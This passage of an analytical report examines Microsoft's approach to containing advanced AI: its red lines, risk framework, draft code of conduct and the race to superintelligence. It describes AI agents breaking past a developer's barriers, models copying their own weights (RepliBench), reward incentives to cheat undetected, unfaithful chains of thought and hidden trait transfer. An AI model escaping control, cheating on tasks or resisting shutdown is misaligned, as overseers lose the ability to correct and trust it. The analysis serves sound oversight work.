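### Can anyone measure the limits?

The definition combines limits on generality, autonomy and self-improvement. A system can have any one of these limits without the others. A chess program, for example, is narrow but plays without supervision, while a chatbot can discuss almost any subject but responds only when prompted.

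Generality is hard to define, even though developers can easily test for it. They can give a coding model exams in chemistry or law, but the exams cover only the subjects that someone thought of, and a poor score may mean that the model needs only a little more training. People also draw the boundaries of a domain by convention. Medicine includes biology, statistics and talking to patients, and programming extends to nearly anything a computer can do. Making a system less general reduces risk only when the abilities it lacks are dangerous. For example, a system that was superhuman at many harmless subjects would be safer than one that was superhuman only at breaking into computers.

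Operators can measure a system's autonomy more directly because much of it depends on what they allow. They can count the steps the system takes between human approvals and list the accounts and networks it can use. bb.lv's *ИИ может создать «кремниевый вид», соперничающий с людьми* (2026) reports a BBC interview in which Suleyman said he worries about AI systems acting independently, setting goals, earning money, owning assets and running businesses. He said systems with these powers would amount to a new "silicon species" competing with people for resources, even if their designers had made them care about humanity.

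An auditor can check whether an AI controls a bank account, but checking whether the AI sets its own goals is much harder. This is because any agent with a long task has to set itself smaller goals, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

Limits on autonomy reduce risk by giving people a chance to stop a harmful step. That chance shrinks as agents get faster. If an agent requests approval 1,000 times in an eight-hour day, its supervisor has about 29 seconds for each request and will probably stop reading them. Customers also want agents that need less attention. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) advertises prices that let a customer "run agents 24-7", which few customers could do while approving every step.

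Suleyman's argument for permanent containment depends most on limiting AI's self-improvement. One such limit is easy to verify, because a developer can freeze a model's weights at release and confirm that the deployed copy matches the one testers examined. But AI can also improve between versions. If engineers use a coding model to write its successor's training software, AI is helping to improve AI even though no model alters itself. A developer could measure how much of that work people still do or check, but there is no agreed level below which people have lost control of it.

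Suleyman has spoken both for and against self-improvement. NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* (2026) reports that in a podcast he described a superintelligence that improves itself, sets its own objectives and acts independently of people as "the anti-goal". But in an interview about the launch of his team, he said that performance gains would come from recursive self-improvement, and that Microsoft was also pursuing it and should be. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* quotes him as calling the decision of when to let AI systems learn on their own "a difficult one to manage". These statements are compatible if he objects only to self-improvement that people don't direct. His argument would then depend on distinguishing directed from undirected self-improvement, which his essay doesn't do.

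### Why a narrow system might be easier to contain

A system can far exceed people in one domain without becoming hard to control. Chess programs have been able to beat the best human players since the 1990s, and none has needed to be contained. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, quickly does work that could take a laboratory months or years, and it poses no danger of escape.

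Narrow systems are easier to contain because they lack the abilities an escape would require, such as writing an attack on a computer or persuading a guard. Engineers can also restrict what they produce. A program that looks at an X-ray and picks one of 200 diagnoses has no way to output a computer virus. Unusual behaviour is also easier to notice. If a transcription model tried to open a network connection, monitoring software could flag it, whereas a general-purpose agent may do so routinely. The debate about the halting problem also favours narrow systems, because engineers can prove more about programs that do only a few things.

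All this assumes that the system is narrow because it never learned anything else. Developers can also take a broadly trained model and tune it for one job. Such a model may keep much of its wider knowledge, and users may be able to get round the training or instructions that keep it to its task, so chess programs and AlphaFold are weak evidence about how it would behave. Microsoft does at least some of this tuning. Ali Farhadi, who leads the company's superintelligence team, discussed building frontier models and tuning them for particular industries in an interview in *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026).

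The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* points out that a model specialised for everyday coding will be worse at advanced mathematics or scientific research. Specialisation therefore offers some protection against a system that could outdo people at everything, but little against harm that requires only the skills the model has kept.

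### Dangerous knowledge in a single domain

MAI Cyber 2 Flash, one of the models that Microsoft announced at Ignite, finds weaknesses in software, checks that they are real and helps to repair them, according to *Frontalangriff auf OpenAI und Anthropic* (Gerke, 2026). Microsoft AI claims that the model beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one security benchmark at less than 2 per cent of the cost per task. The company chose the benchmark, so the comparison may favour its model. The model has a clear domain, and Microsoft is initially offering it only to a small group of customers.

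The precaution makes sense, because an attacker could use the same weaknesses that a defender wants to repair. But it also means that Microsoft doesn't rely on narrowness to make this model safe. A lower price would increase the danger if the model leaked, since more people could afford to run it. The choice of domain doesn't make escape less likely either, because an AI would need skill at computer security to get past the barriers around it.

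Biology and chemistry raise the same difficulty. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, reported changing a drug-design program to seek toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed about 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. Nobody made the molecules, and many might have been impractical to make or less poisonous than predicted. But the program was domain-specific, as Suleyman recommends, and the researchers needed only a small change to give it a dangerous purpose.

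Suleyman's premise is much stronger for the risk that an AI system acts autonomously than for the risk that people misuse it. A narrow system is usually less able to pursue a plan of its own, but a person can still use it to carry out a harmful one.

### Specialists with a general planner

Another AI can also supply the plan, and the combined system can then be general even if a company kept each specialist narrow. Suppose the company has eight specialist systems and a general planner that can call on them in any order. A five-step plan could use them in 8^5, or 32,768, possible sequences, while testing each specialist alone takes only eight rounds of tests. One specialist might search the chemical literature, another design molecules and a third order materials. Each could pass its own tests, and the planner could still use all three to make a poison.

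Microsoft already sells products that join models together. Gerke describes Microsoft-Decision-1.1, which chooses a suitable language model for a request, ranks tasks and classifies data. It directs work but does not pursue a goal through many steps. Microsoft Discovery comes closer to doing so. It is a research platform on which specialised agents generate hypotheses and test them in a continuous loop, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft AI CEO outlines hopes to build “humanist superintelligence”* (2026). People deploy the agents for a particular project, which limits the danger, but the agents can use one result to decide what to try next.

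A group of specialists could still be easier to supervise than one large model. Suleyman told Albergotti that people need to control AI in language they understand, which excludes the columns of numbers inside a model. If specialists can communicate only in plain English through a channel the operator records, a supervisor can read the messages and cut the planner off from the ordering system. This works as long as the messages are honest and few enough to check. The operator must also keep approving new connections one at a time, even when customers want everything to work together.

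### Microsoft's own models

Microsoft's medical example, MAI-DxO, is domain-specific, as are the company's image generators and speech transcription models. Suleyman says MAI-DxO, an "orchestrator", solved 85 per cent of a medical journal's diagnostic challenges, against about 20 per cent for doctors.

The AI companion is not limited to one domain, because it has to be able to discuss almost any subject. In Suleyman's essay, it helps everyone learn, act, be productive and feel supported, and it works alongside teachers on whatever a student is studying. Yet *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), a shorter version for the opinion site Project Syndicate, lists companions among its examples of "domain-specific breakthroughs". Companions could also influence people more than most software does, because users would confide in them and ask their advice. Letting a companion talk but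 not act would limit its autonomy, but it would also leave out part of what Suleyman promises.

His third example, clean energy, covers batteries, power grids, new materials, carbon removal and nuclear fusion. A separate narrow system could work on each of these, but a single AI that advanced all of them would be close to a general scientist.

MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft released in 2026 as its first reasoning model, is also general. Microsoft's *MAI Thinking 1* reports that the model has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion at a time, and describes its initial training text as "general-purpose", with code, academic writing, mathematics and books. Suleyman presented it with six other models at Microsoft's Build conference as part of the work towards humanist superintelligence. According to TechRadar, he explained the term there by its purpose, as AI that serves people and doesn't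 replace them, so a general system could meet that description.

The coding models are harder to classify. Microsoft presents MAI-Code-1 and its successor, MAI Code 2, as models for code. But Nadella told investors in July that a smaller version, MAI-Code-1-Flash, matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). Microsoft later turned MAI Code 2 Flash into an office model that also helps people write in Word and analyses their Teams conversations, as InfoCity's *Microsoft выпустил ИИ-модель MAI Code 2* (2026) reports. Microsoft can adapt these models to other work too easily for their specialism in code to count as a boundary.

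Microsoft is also building a larger general model. Exame reports that the company trained MAI-Base-2, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16,000 Nvidia processors for 38 days in August and September 2026. Microsoft tested it on code, question answering, science and mathematics. In mid-October the company was still refining the model, which it planned to license to trusted partners.

Suleyman could reply that he only said humanist superintelligence would "tend towards" particular domains, and that a general model can be the basis for specialised products. That fairly describes what Microsoft is doing, but it also means the company has to contain the general model before anyone specialises it. The argument that narrow systems are easier to contain doesn't apply to general models, so for those Microsoft has to rely on the limits on autonomy and self-improvement, and on rules that keep the models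 subordinate to people.

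## Microsoft's red lines on autonomy, self-improvement and self-replication

Red lines are capabilities or behaviours that a developer says it will not build, permit or release, and they are the firmest limits it can set on a general model.

A red line needs a stated threshold, a test, a consequence and someone to enforce it. England's drink-driving law has all of these. The threshold is 80 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood, and the police can test for it. The courts normally take away a convicted driver's licence for at least a year, whether or not the driver agrees. If drivers chose their own limit, tested themselves and decided when to stop driving, the law would have very little effect.

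Microsoft's red lines appear in a pledge Suleyman made in December 2025, a risk framework the company revised in February 2026, and the draft code of conduct from September 2026.

### The pledge to stop

Suleyman said Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that "has the potential to run away from us", according to Bloomberg. In the same interview, he said that Microsoft had spent the previous 18 months on general-purpose AI and could now work on methods that might outperform people at every task, as reported in CNews' *Microsoft пообещала прекратить разработку сверхинтеллекта, если он станет угрозой для человечества* (2025). He was therefore promising to stop this new work if it became dangerous.

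The pledge has a clear consequence but no threshold or test. If "potential" means any realistic chance of getting past a developer's barriers, OpenAI's agents had that potential in July 2026, and a company with comparable agents would have to stop now. If it means a probable and permanent escape from all human control, the pledge may not restrict anything Microsoft is building today. Suleyman would also have to enforce it himself, and a successor could abandon it without breaking a written rule.

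### The Frontier Governance Framework

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* is much closer to a working red line. It grew out of voluntary commitments that Microsoft and fifteen other developers made in May 2024. It covers five capabilities: helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; helping them carry out serious cyberattacks; advanced autonomy; loss of control; and large-scale manipulation of people.

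Microsoft first gives its most advanced models difficult general tests in areas such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and tool use. It does this several times during training, again before deployment, and then at least every six months. A model that does well gets a deeper assessment, in which testers try to bring out its full abilities, for instance by connecting it to tools or having several agents work together. The testers then rate the model low, medium, high or critical on each capability.

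A model rated high or critical needs further review before deployment, as well as protections that bring the rating down to medium or low. If Microsoft finds a risk that it can't reduce enough, it promises to "pause development and deployment" until it can. That is less than Suleyman pledged, because the pause ends when the company decides that its safeguards are sufficient.

The framework almost certainly applies to MAI-Base-2, Microsoft's large general model. The first round of tests is compulsory for models that fall under the frontier rules of the EU AI Act. Even if the 16,000 processors that trained MAI-Base-2 were no faster than H100s and ran at 40 per cent of their speed, in 38 days they would have performed

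16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 38 × 86,400 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 calculations,

about twice the European threshold. The rule for tuned models is looser. Tuning triggers the tests only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model, and a company can usually specialise a model with far less. A model that has already had a deeper assessment gets another one if the tuning might affect a tracked capability, which closes part of this gap.

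Microsoft also lets its testers consider how much a model adds to what people can already get elsewhere, including from open-weight models. This is reasonable in a single case, because withholding a model does little good if anyone can download an equivalent. But if every developer reasons this way, the limit loosens each time one of them releases a model that exceeds it.

Executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, make the final decision on deployment. Internal auditors and the board provide oversight, and employees can report concerns anonymously. Microsoft experts who are independent of the development team decide whether to involve outside experts. Microsoft therefore has some discretion over the disclosure to "responsible third parties" that Suleyman demanded of the whole industry when he spoke to Herrera. California law requires the largest frontier developers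 to follow the frameworks they publish and lets the state seek up to $1 million per violation. Microsoft could easily afford the fine, but a court case would make the violation public.

Loss of control is the capability closest to Suleyman's pledge, but the framework has no levels for it. Microsoft defines loss of control as the ability to undermine human control so that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a deployed model. In February 2026 the company was still researching how to test for it and how much of this risk to accept.

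### What the draft code requires

The framework mainly concerns what a model can do, while Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* concerns how it should behave. According to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*, Suleyman called the code a constitution of sorts and said Microsoft would use it to train its models. The consultation on the code ended in late October, and ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reported that the revised version would follow towards the end of 2026. Models that Microsoft sold before then were therefore not trained on the revised code.

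The code takes precedence over everything else. The operator's policies come second, and the user's instructions come third. An operator is a business that builds a model into its own service. Operators and users can adjust a model's behaviour, but they can't switch off the Absolute Constraints or the Human Control Requirements.

The Absolute Constraints deal mainly with harm that people might do with a model. They rule out help with weapons, terrorism, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and the sexual exploitation of children. Microsoft also excludes erotic and romantic role play, according to Origo's *A Microsoft meghúzta a vörös vonalat* (2026). Some of these lines depend on who is asking. Help Net Security notes that a model may develop and test a proof-of-concept exploit, a program that demonstrates a weakness by using it, for authorised defensive work, though a criminal could want the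 same program. Microsoft also acknowledges that some authorised organisations, for example in national security, may need capabilities that ordinary settings don't provide. If it relaxes a constraint for them, that constraint will be absolute only in the sense that customers can't lift it themselves.

The Human Control Requirements cover the model's own conduct. A model must:

- accept attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down;
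- stay within the scope that people have authorised, and use only the access it needs;
- not start goals of its own, give itself more access or get round the restrictions of its environment;
- not hide traces of its actions from human auditors;
- stop working when its authorisation runs out.

Models must also communicate in a way that people can easily understand, so that researchers and monitoring software can follow what they are doing. According to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026), this applies both to messages between agents and to a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. But a readable chain of thought can still omit what influenced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints to test questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed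 the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought only about a quarter of the time.

### Rules that a model learns

In January 2026 Suleyman compared alignment without enforceable limits to "asking nicely". A rule that a model learns in training is alignment in his sense, however strictly Microsoft words it. The company also plans monitoring and guardrails, which count as containment if they still work when the model does not behave as trained. An engineer who can cut the power to a data centre can stop a model whether or not it accepts shutdown, so the requirement to accept shutdown matters most where people cannot cut the power or would notice too late to do so.

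Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model should fail a task rather than break the rulebook to complete it. This rule addresses behaviour like that of OpenAI's agents in July. Whether models learn to follow it depends on how Microsoft scores them, because developers train agents by rewarding results.

Suppose that a completed task earns one point, and that an honest failure and a detected violation both earn nothing. A model that can't complete the task honestly then loses nothing by cheating, since it might get away with it. Now suppose that a detected violation costs L points and that the developer detects a share q of violations. Cheating still pays on average if

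(1 − q) − q × L > 0, or q < 1 / (1 + L).

The Indian Express reports that the code treats any violation as a failure. Scoring a violation like an ordinary failure would be too lenient, so Microsoft has to make the penalty considerably larger. With a penalty of nine points, cheating is no longer worthwhile once Microsoft catches more than one violation in ten.

Microsoft has started to build tests for the code. According to InfoCom, the first version covers 15 basic behaviours and breaks each into features that testers can score. In one scenario, a user interrupts a model that is moving files. The model should stop without undoing the completed transfers, because undoing them would be further work that nobody had asked for. The example is useful because a helpful assistant might well try to tidy up.

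The sample scenarios are conversations that Microsoft generated with MAI-Thinking-1, so they reveal little about how a model behaves when it has tools. Published accounts of the draft mention reviews before and after deployment, but no score below which Microsoft would withhold a model.

Even good tests can't confirm that a model will never resist shutdown. If it doesn't resist in 3,000 realistic trials, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about one in 1,000, because 0.999^3000 is about 0.05. A model with a rate just under that could resist almost 1,000 times a day if it handled a million tasks a day, so an external switch has to cover the cases that training misses.

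### How long an agent may work alone

The framework measures autonomy by how long a person would need for the same work.

| Level | What the model can do by itself | What Microsoft requires |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A few basic tasks, including software tasks that take a person less than an hour | The company's normal rules |
| Medium | More complex tasks, including software tasks that take a person a few hours, with human help when something complicated goes wrong | The company's normal rules |
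| High | A range of tasks that take a person several days, including recovery from complicated errors, or the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level | Further review and safeguards |
| Critical | The whole of AI research and development, much faster and at a fraction of the cost of human labour | Further review and safeguards |

The time a person would need to do the same work is a better measure of an agent's autonomous work than the time the agent spends running. An agent that watches a server for a month and sends one message has run alone for a long time without doing much. An agent that works 40 times as fast as a person finishes three eight-hour days of work in 36 minutes, so a supervisor who checked once an hour might not look until the job was finished.

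The levels don't specify how often the model has to succeed. An agent that completes 90 per cent of one-hour steps correctly and can't repair its mistakes would finish a 24-step job only about 8 per cent of the time (0.9^24), so one tester might rate it medium and another high. The levels also don't cover a model that can reliably do one day's work, which falls between "a few hours" and "multiple days".

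Bringing a high rating back down to medium is harder for autonomy than for weapons. If a model refuses to help with nerve agents, most users can no longer use that capability. But customers pay for coding agents because the agents can work for a long time without help, so a version that refused to do so would be hard to sell. Microsoft could instead monitor the agent or restrict who may use it, which would lower the risk but leave the capability unchanged. Microsoft writes in one place that safeguards must keep a model's risk at low or medium, and in another that the model's capabilities must be rated low or medium once safeguards are in place. Only the risk standard would allow the release of a very autonomous agent.

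Under the draft code, an agent must stop when its authorisation ends. Neither the framework nor the code's published rules set a maximum time, so an operator could presumably authorise an agent for a year. That may be sensible, because an agent sorting old photographs can safely run for longer than one moving money, but it leaves the strictness of the limit to whoever grants the authorisation.

### Models that help to build their successors

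A coding model does not cross Microsoft's red line just by writing training software for the next model. If an engineer assigned the work and the model stayed within its permissions, it has not set its own goals or taken extra access. The draft code thus distinguishes self-improvement that people have authorised from other self-improvement, which Suleyman's 2025 essay did not do.

Under the framework, a model that did such work at expert level could reach the high level for autonomy, because that level includes doing the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert. It would reach the critical level only if it could "fully automate the AI R&D pipeline". That threshold comes late. Let a be the share of research work that AI does, and s how many times faster than people it does it. The speed-up for the whole project is then

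1 / ((1 − a) + a / s).

If AI did 90 per cent of the work 100 times as fast, research would go about nine times as fast. People would still be doing a tenth of the work, so the pipeline would not be fully automated. In practice the speed-up would be smaller, because faster coding doesn't speed up training runs or other experiments. But a laboratory could stop understanding what it was building well before it reached the critical level.

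By 2025 AI was already doing some of this work. In April Nadella estimated that software had written 20 to 30 per cent of the code in Microsoft's repositories. In May Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent based on its Gemini models, had sped up one of the calculations used in training Gemini by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. In a literal sense, an AI system was improving the development of its successors, though engineers had chosen the problem and could check the answer. Coding models have become much more capable since.

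A saving of 1 per cent is not a runaway process, though it would matter more if each improvement led to a larger one. If each gain were half the size of the one before, gains starting at 1 per cent would add up to no more than 2 per cent. If each were one and a half times the one before, the tenth alone would be about 38 per cent. Developers could try to measure the ratio of each gain to the one before, from one model to the next, which would be a better warning sign than the share of code that AI writes. Microsoft's framework does not include such a measure.

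The framework also ties its extra requirements to deployment, which it does not define. A model used only by Microsoft's engineers could contribute a great deal to building its successor without reaching a deployment decision. The pause clause covers development, but it applies only if someone has identified the risk.

Human approval also protects less when people can't see what they are approving. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything with an obvious meaning and trained a second model on the lists, and the second model came to prefer owls too. The effect appeared when both models started from the same base. The same method also passed on harmful tendencies. An engineer who read every number would have found nothing wrong, so rules requiring readable communication would not have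 helped. Developers who train a model on its predecessor's output need to test the new model's behaviour as well as inspect the data.

### Copies that nobody authorised

An AI system self-replicates when it copies itself to another computer and runs there. The danger is a copy that people did not authorise and can't switch off. A red line can't forbid all copying, because cloud software starts extra copies of a model whenever demand rises. Neither the framework nor the code's published rules mention self-replication, though an agent that copied itself without permission would break several of those rules.

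Britain's AI Security Institute has studied self-replication most closely. Its test suite RepliBench, from April 2025, divides it into four stages: obtaining money and computing power, getting the model's weights out, installing them on a new machine, and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 of the 20 in their hardest versions. The models could rent cloud servers and get weights past simple security, but they had trouble with identity checks and with setting up lasting copies.

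In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported that the leading models' success rate on its self-replication tests rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to more than 60 per cent in 2025. It still thought a real attempt would be unlikely to succeed.

A model that succeeds in only about 7 per cent of independent attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The tests mostly assess each stage separately. A model with a 60 per cent chance at each of four stages would get through all of them about 13 per cent of the time (0.6^4), and real companies have better defences than a test environment. However, even a low success rate matters when many agents can try. If 700 agents each had an independent 1 per cent chance, at least one would almost certainly succeed, though in reality the same defence might stop all of them. The tests measure ability, so they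 can't show how likely a model is to try.

A slow outbound connection gives some protection against unauthorised copies, however the model behaves. MAI-Thinking-1 has roughly a trillion parameters, which take up about a terabyte if each is stored in one byte. Copying them out would take a little over two hours at one gigabit per second and 93 days at one megabit per second. The slower connection could still carry roughly 20,000 words of text every second. An agent that handles video or large files would need more bandwidth, and an attacker might compress the weights, but a slow connection would give people weeks to notice the copying instead of hours.

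Microsoft says it will "likely" require physical limits on bandwidth, among other measures, but only for models at the critical level. No level of self-replication in the framework would place a model at the critical level.

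## Whether a company can race and contain at once

Red lines limit what a company does with the systems it builds. Suleyman's own statements also raise the question of whether Microsoft should be building towards superintelligence at all:

1. A company should not build an AI system that it can't contain.
2. Nobody yet knows how to contain a superintelligence.
3. Microsoft is building a superintelligence.
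4. Microsoft is therefore doing something it should not do.

Suleyman has said something close to each of the premises. *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (The News International, 2026) reports that he told Axios "if we can't align it we should not build it". He mentioned only alignment, but he usually puts containment first, so the rule presumably covers containment too. He conceded the second premise in his November 2025 essay, and near the end of it he announced "the superintelligence we're going to build".

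Someone could sincerely believe all three premises without noticing what follows from them, but anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. A defender of Microsoft can say that its systems are not the dangerous kind, that it will stop before it builds that kind, or that having a careful company at the frontier is better than having none. The defender could give any of these replies and still agree that containing a superintelligence is an unsolved problem.

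### The agreement with OpenAI

The agreement with OpenAI that barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI alone also capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* (2025). Suleyman told them this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale. The two companies lifted the ban on 28 October 2025 but kept a cap, now much higher, on models that use OpenAI's technology. Nine days later Suleyman announced the superintelligence team.

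Containment was still unsolved after those nine days, so it seems that the contract, rather than a judgement about safety, had been holding Microsoft back. The old cap was also a rare example of an enforceable limit on what a company may build, which Suleyman recommends. However, it left OpenAI free to train models of any size.

After the revision Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion at the time. OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Three weeks later Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of Azure computing. Microsoft can therefore profit from its competitors' race to superintelligence even if its own team holds back.

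### Money, chips and rank

Microsoft's capital spending was $37.5 billion in the last three months of 2025. About two-thirds went on short-lived equipment, mainly chips. Nadella had told investors in October that the company would expand its AI computing capacity by more than 80 per cent within a year and roughly double its data-centre footprint within two years.

Much of this capacity serves cloud customers. Microsoft trained MAI-1-preview, its first large in-house language model, on 15,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft launches new AI models MAI-Voice-1 and MAI-1 Preview*. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would have cost $450 million, or 1.2 per cent of Microsoft's capital spending in that quarter. By November 2025 the superintelligence team also had a cluster of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips, according to Suleyman's essay.

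Microsoft has since given its own models more attention. Albergotti reported that when the team started, Suleyman still helped shape Copilot, the Edge browser, the Bing search engine and Microsoft's advertising business. In March 2026 Nadella put another executive, Jacob Andreou, in charge of Copilot so that Suleyman could concentrate on building models.

These models appear to be behind the leaders in general ability. In August 2025 MAI-1-preview ranked 13th when it entered LMArena, a site where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. MAI-Thinking-1 later scored 97.0 per cent on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition, according to EarlyTerms' *MAI models* (2026), but other developers' models had already come close to full marks, so the score can't show who is ahead. Microsoft AI advertises the model's reasoning as "competitive" at a "mid-weight price",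 which is not a claim to lead. In early December 2026 the newsletter writer thezvi, in *AI #197*, called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model and said he mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

### Whether Microsoft is building something else

Suleyman's main reply to the charge of inconsistency is that Microsoft is building humanist superintelligence, which differs from the kind that nobody can contain. If he is right, the argument uses "superintelligence" in two senses. The second premise is about a system that exceeds people at everything and keeps improving itself, whereas Microsoft wants to build a series of limited systems, such as one for medicine. The third premise would then be false in the second premise's sense of the word.

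This reply works for a program that only diagnoses diseases, but less well for Microsoft as a whole, because the company also trains large general models and is now free to work on AI that might outperform people at every task. Even for the medical system, he claims only that the containment problems are "less severe". A general model well short of superintelligence may be safe to build today, but Microsoft needs a way to tell when a successor is no longer safe to build.

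### Whether Microsoft would stop in time

Microsoft could work towards a system that it can't contain without ever building it, by improving its models until it reaches a red line and then stopping. If it did stop there, the third premise would again be false.

Suleyman's pledge to stop has no threshold fixed in advance. Mountaineers often set a turnaround time before they leave camp, because they know that near the summit they will find reasons to carry on. If each new model is only a little more capable than the last, the step that goes too far may look much like the earlier ones. By then the company will also have spent more, and the reward for finishing will seem closer.

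Some of Suleyman's later statements commit Microsoft to less than the pledge did. In September 2026 the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid reported that he did not rule out slowing the development of the most advanced models when safety measures can't keep up. He didn't say who would decide when that point had been reached. His statement about consciousness in training was also weaker. Business Today quoted him as promising only to "call for everyone to stop", which a company can do while it keeps working and waits for the others to agree.

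### A careful company at the frontier

Microsoft could also reject the rule that a company should never build what it can't contain. If other companies will build superintelligence anyway, Microsoft can't prevent it by staying out. A careful developer might discover better safety methods, set an example or persuade governments to act. Suleyman has made a national version of this argument. He told Goldman and Kahn that faster progress was "critical for America" and for the West, and that developers should go as fast as they can without letting AI harm people.

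This defence depends mostly on how Microsoft affects other developers. Suppose that n other developers each have a small yearly chance p of causing a catastrophe, and that Microsoft adds a chance q of its own. Suppose also that its presence lowers each of the others' risks by a fraction r. Microsoft then makes the world safer if

n × p × r > q.

With nine other developers at 1 per cent each and Microsoft at 0.1 per cent, r only has to exceed about 1.1 per cent, which seems achievable. But if competition from Microsoft led the others to shorten their tests, r would be negative, and no amount of care at Microsoft could make up for it.

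Microsoft has a mixed record of influencing others. AGORA's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023) summarises a document in which the company described a joint board with OpenAI that reviewed frontier models before release. But in 2024 the New York Times reported that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it.

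Suleyman told Bloomberg, as quoted by Open Magazine, that Microsoft owes its reputation to having "been careful". The company's security record, which matters a great deal for containment, is less reassuring. In 2024 an American government review board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate after Chinese hackers read officials' email on its systems.

Other developers use the same defence. Anthropic's founders argued that powerful AI was probably coming anyway and that people who cared about safety should be at the frontier. If every cautious group enters the race for this reason, each will face more competitors and can cite the others as its reason for continuing.

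### Other companies' models on Azure

Microsoft may be careful with its own models, but it also sells access to other companies' models. Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, reports that under the draft code's glossary, the code doesn't cover other models just because Microsoft uses or hosts them. Hürriyet Daily News' *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct* likewise describes it as a code for the in-house MAI models, which Microsoft presents as an alternative to OpenAI's technology. The code therefore doesn't cover the OpenAI models that customers use through Azure.

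Hennis points out that the code therefore applies to a model and not to the product around it. GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant, runs on MAI-Code-1.1-Flash as well as on models from other developers, so a programmer could switch during a task from a model the code covers to one it doesn't.

Microsoft (2023) made a similar distinction in its voluntary commitments of July 2023. It promised that independent experts would test any new, highly capable models it trained itself. For OpenAI's models on Azure, it promised only to refer customers to the test results OpenAI published.

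Part of this difference is reasonable, because the code describes behaviour that a developer has to instil during training, and Microsoft can't retrain another company's model. But a host controls the computers the model runs on, the model's network connections and the customer's account. Limits on these are containment in Suleyman's own sense, and they work no matter who trained the model.

In October 2026 Nadella proposed something similar. Formosa Deportiva's *Microsofts Nadella says AI needs an emergency brake that humans control* reports that he wanted companies to treat frontier models, closed and open-weight, as they treat employees who might betray them. Companies would surround the models with predictable software and human controls, including an "emergency brake" that would let authorised people stop a model mid-task. If Microsoft made this a condition of using Azure, it would contain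 far more AI than its code does. But Nadella's proposal was a post on X, which did not oblige any customer to accept these controls.

### Why each company gains by racing

In his essay, Suleyman wrote that AI development has a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A simple example shows how this can happen. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to Microsoft, and the second is its value to a rival. The numbers are invented, and only their order matters at first.

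| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Microsoft holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Microsoft races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival holds back, Microsoft gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, Microsoft gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is one point better in both cases. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2, although each would prefer that both hold back and get 3.

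Microsoft's stake in OpenAI weakens this temptation when OpenAI is the rival. If Microsoft counts 27 per cent of OpenAI's points as its own, it gets 4.27 points (4 + 0.27 × 1) by racing while OpenAI holds back, and 3.81 (3 + 0.27 × 3) if both hold back. The gain from racing falls from 1 point to 0.46, but racing is still the better choice.

A penalty can change the result. Suppose that someone detects a company that breaks an agreement with probability d and makes it pay F points. Holding back is then the better choice if

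d × F > 1.

Detection without a penalty achieves nothing here, because if F is zero the left side is zero however large d is.

The companies might also value the outcomes differently. If a company thought racing alone carried an even chance of a disaster that would leave everyone with 0 points, racing alone would be worth only 2 points, and it would rather hold back for 3 as long as its rival did too. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The companies would then need only good evidence that the others were holding back. Suleyman's description of acceleration at all costs as a "crazy suicide mission" suggests that he sees the race this way, but an agreement based on assurance requires his competitors to see it this way too.

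Repetition also helps, because a company that breaks an agreement gains one point now but loses a point in every later round if its rival then races as well. A patient company would therefore keep the agreement. This works only while there are later rounds, so a company that expects the first superintelligence to decide the race for good has much less reason to care what its rivals do afterwards.

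### The calls for coordination in September 2026

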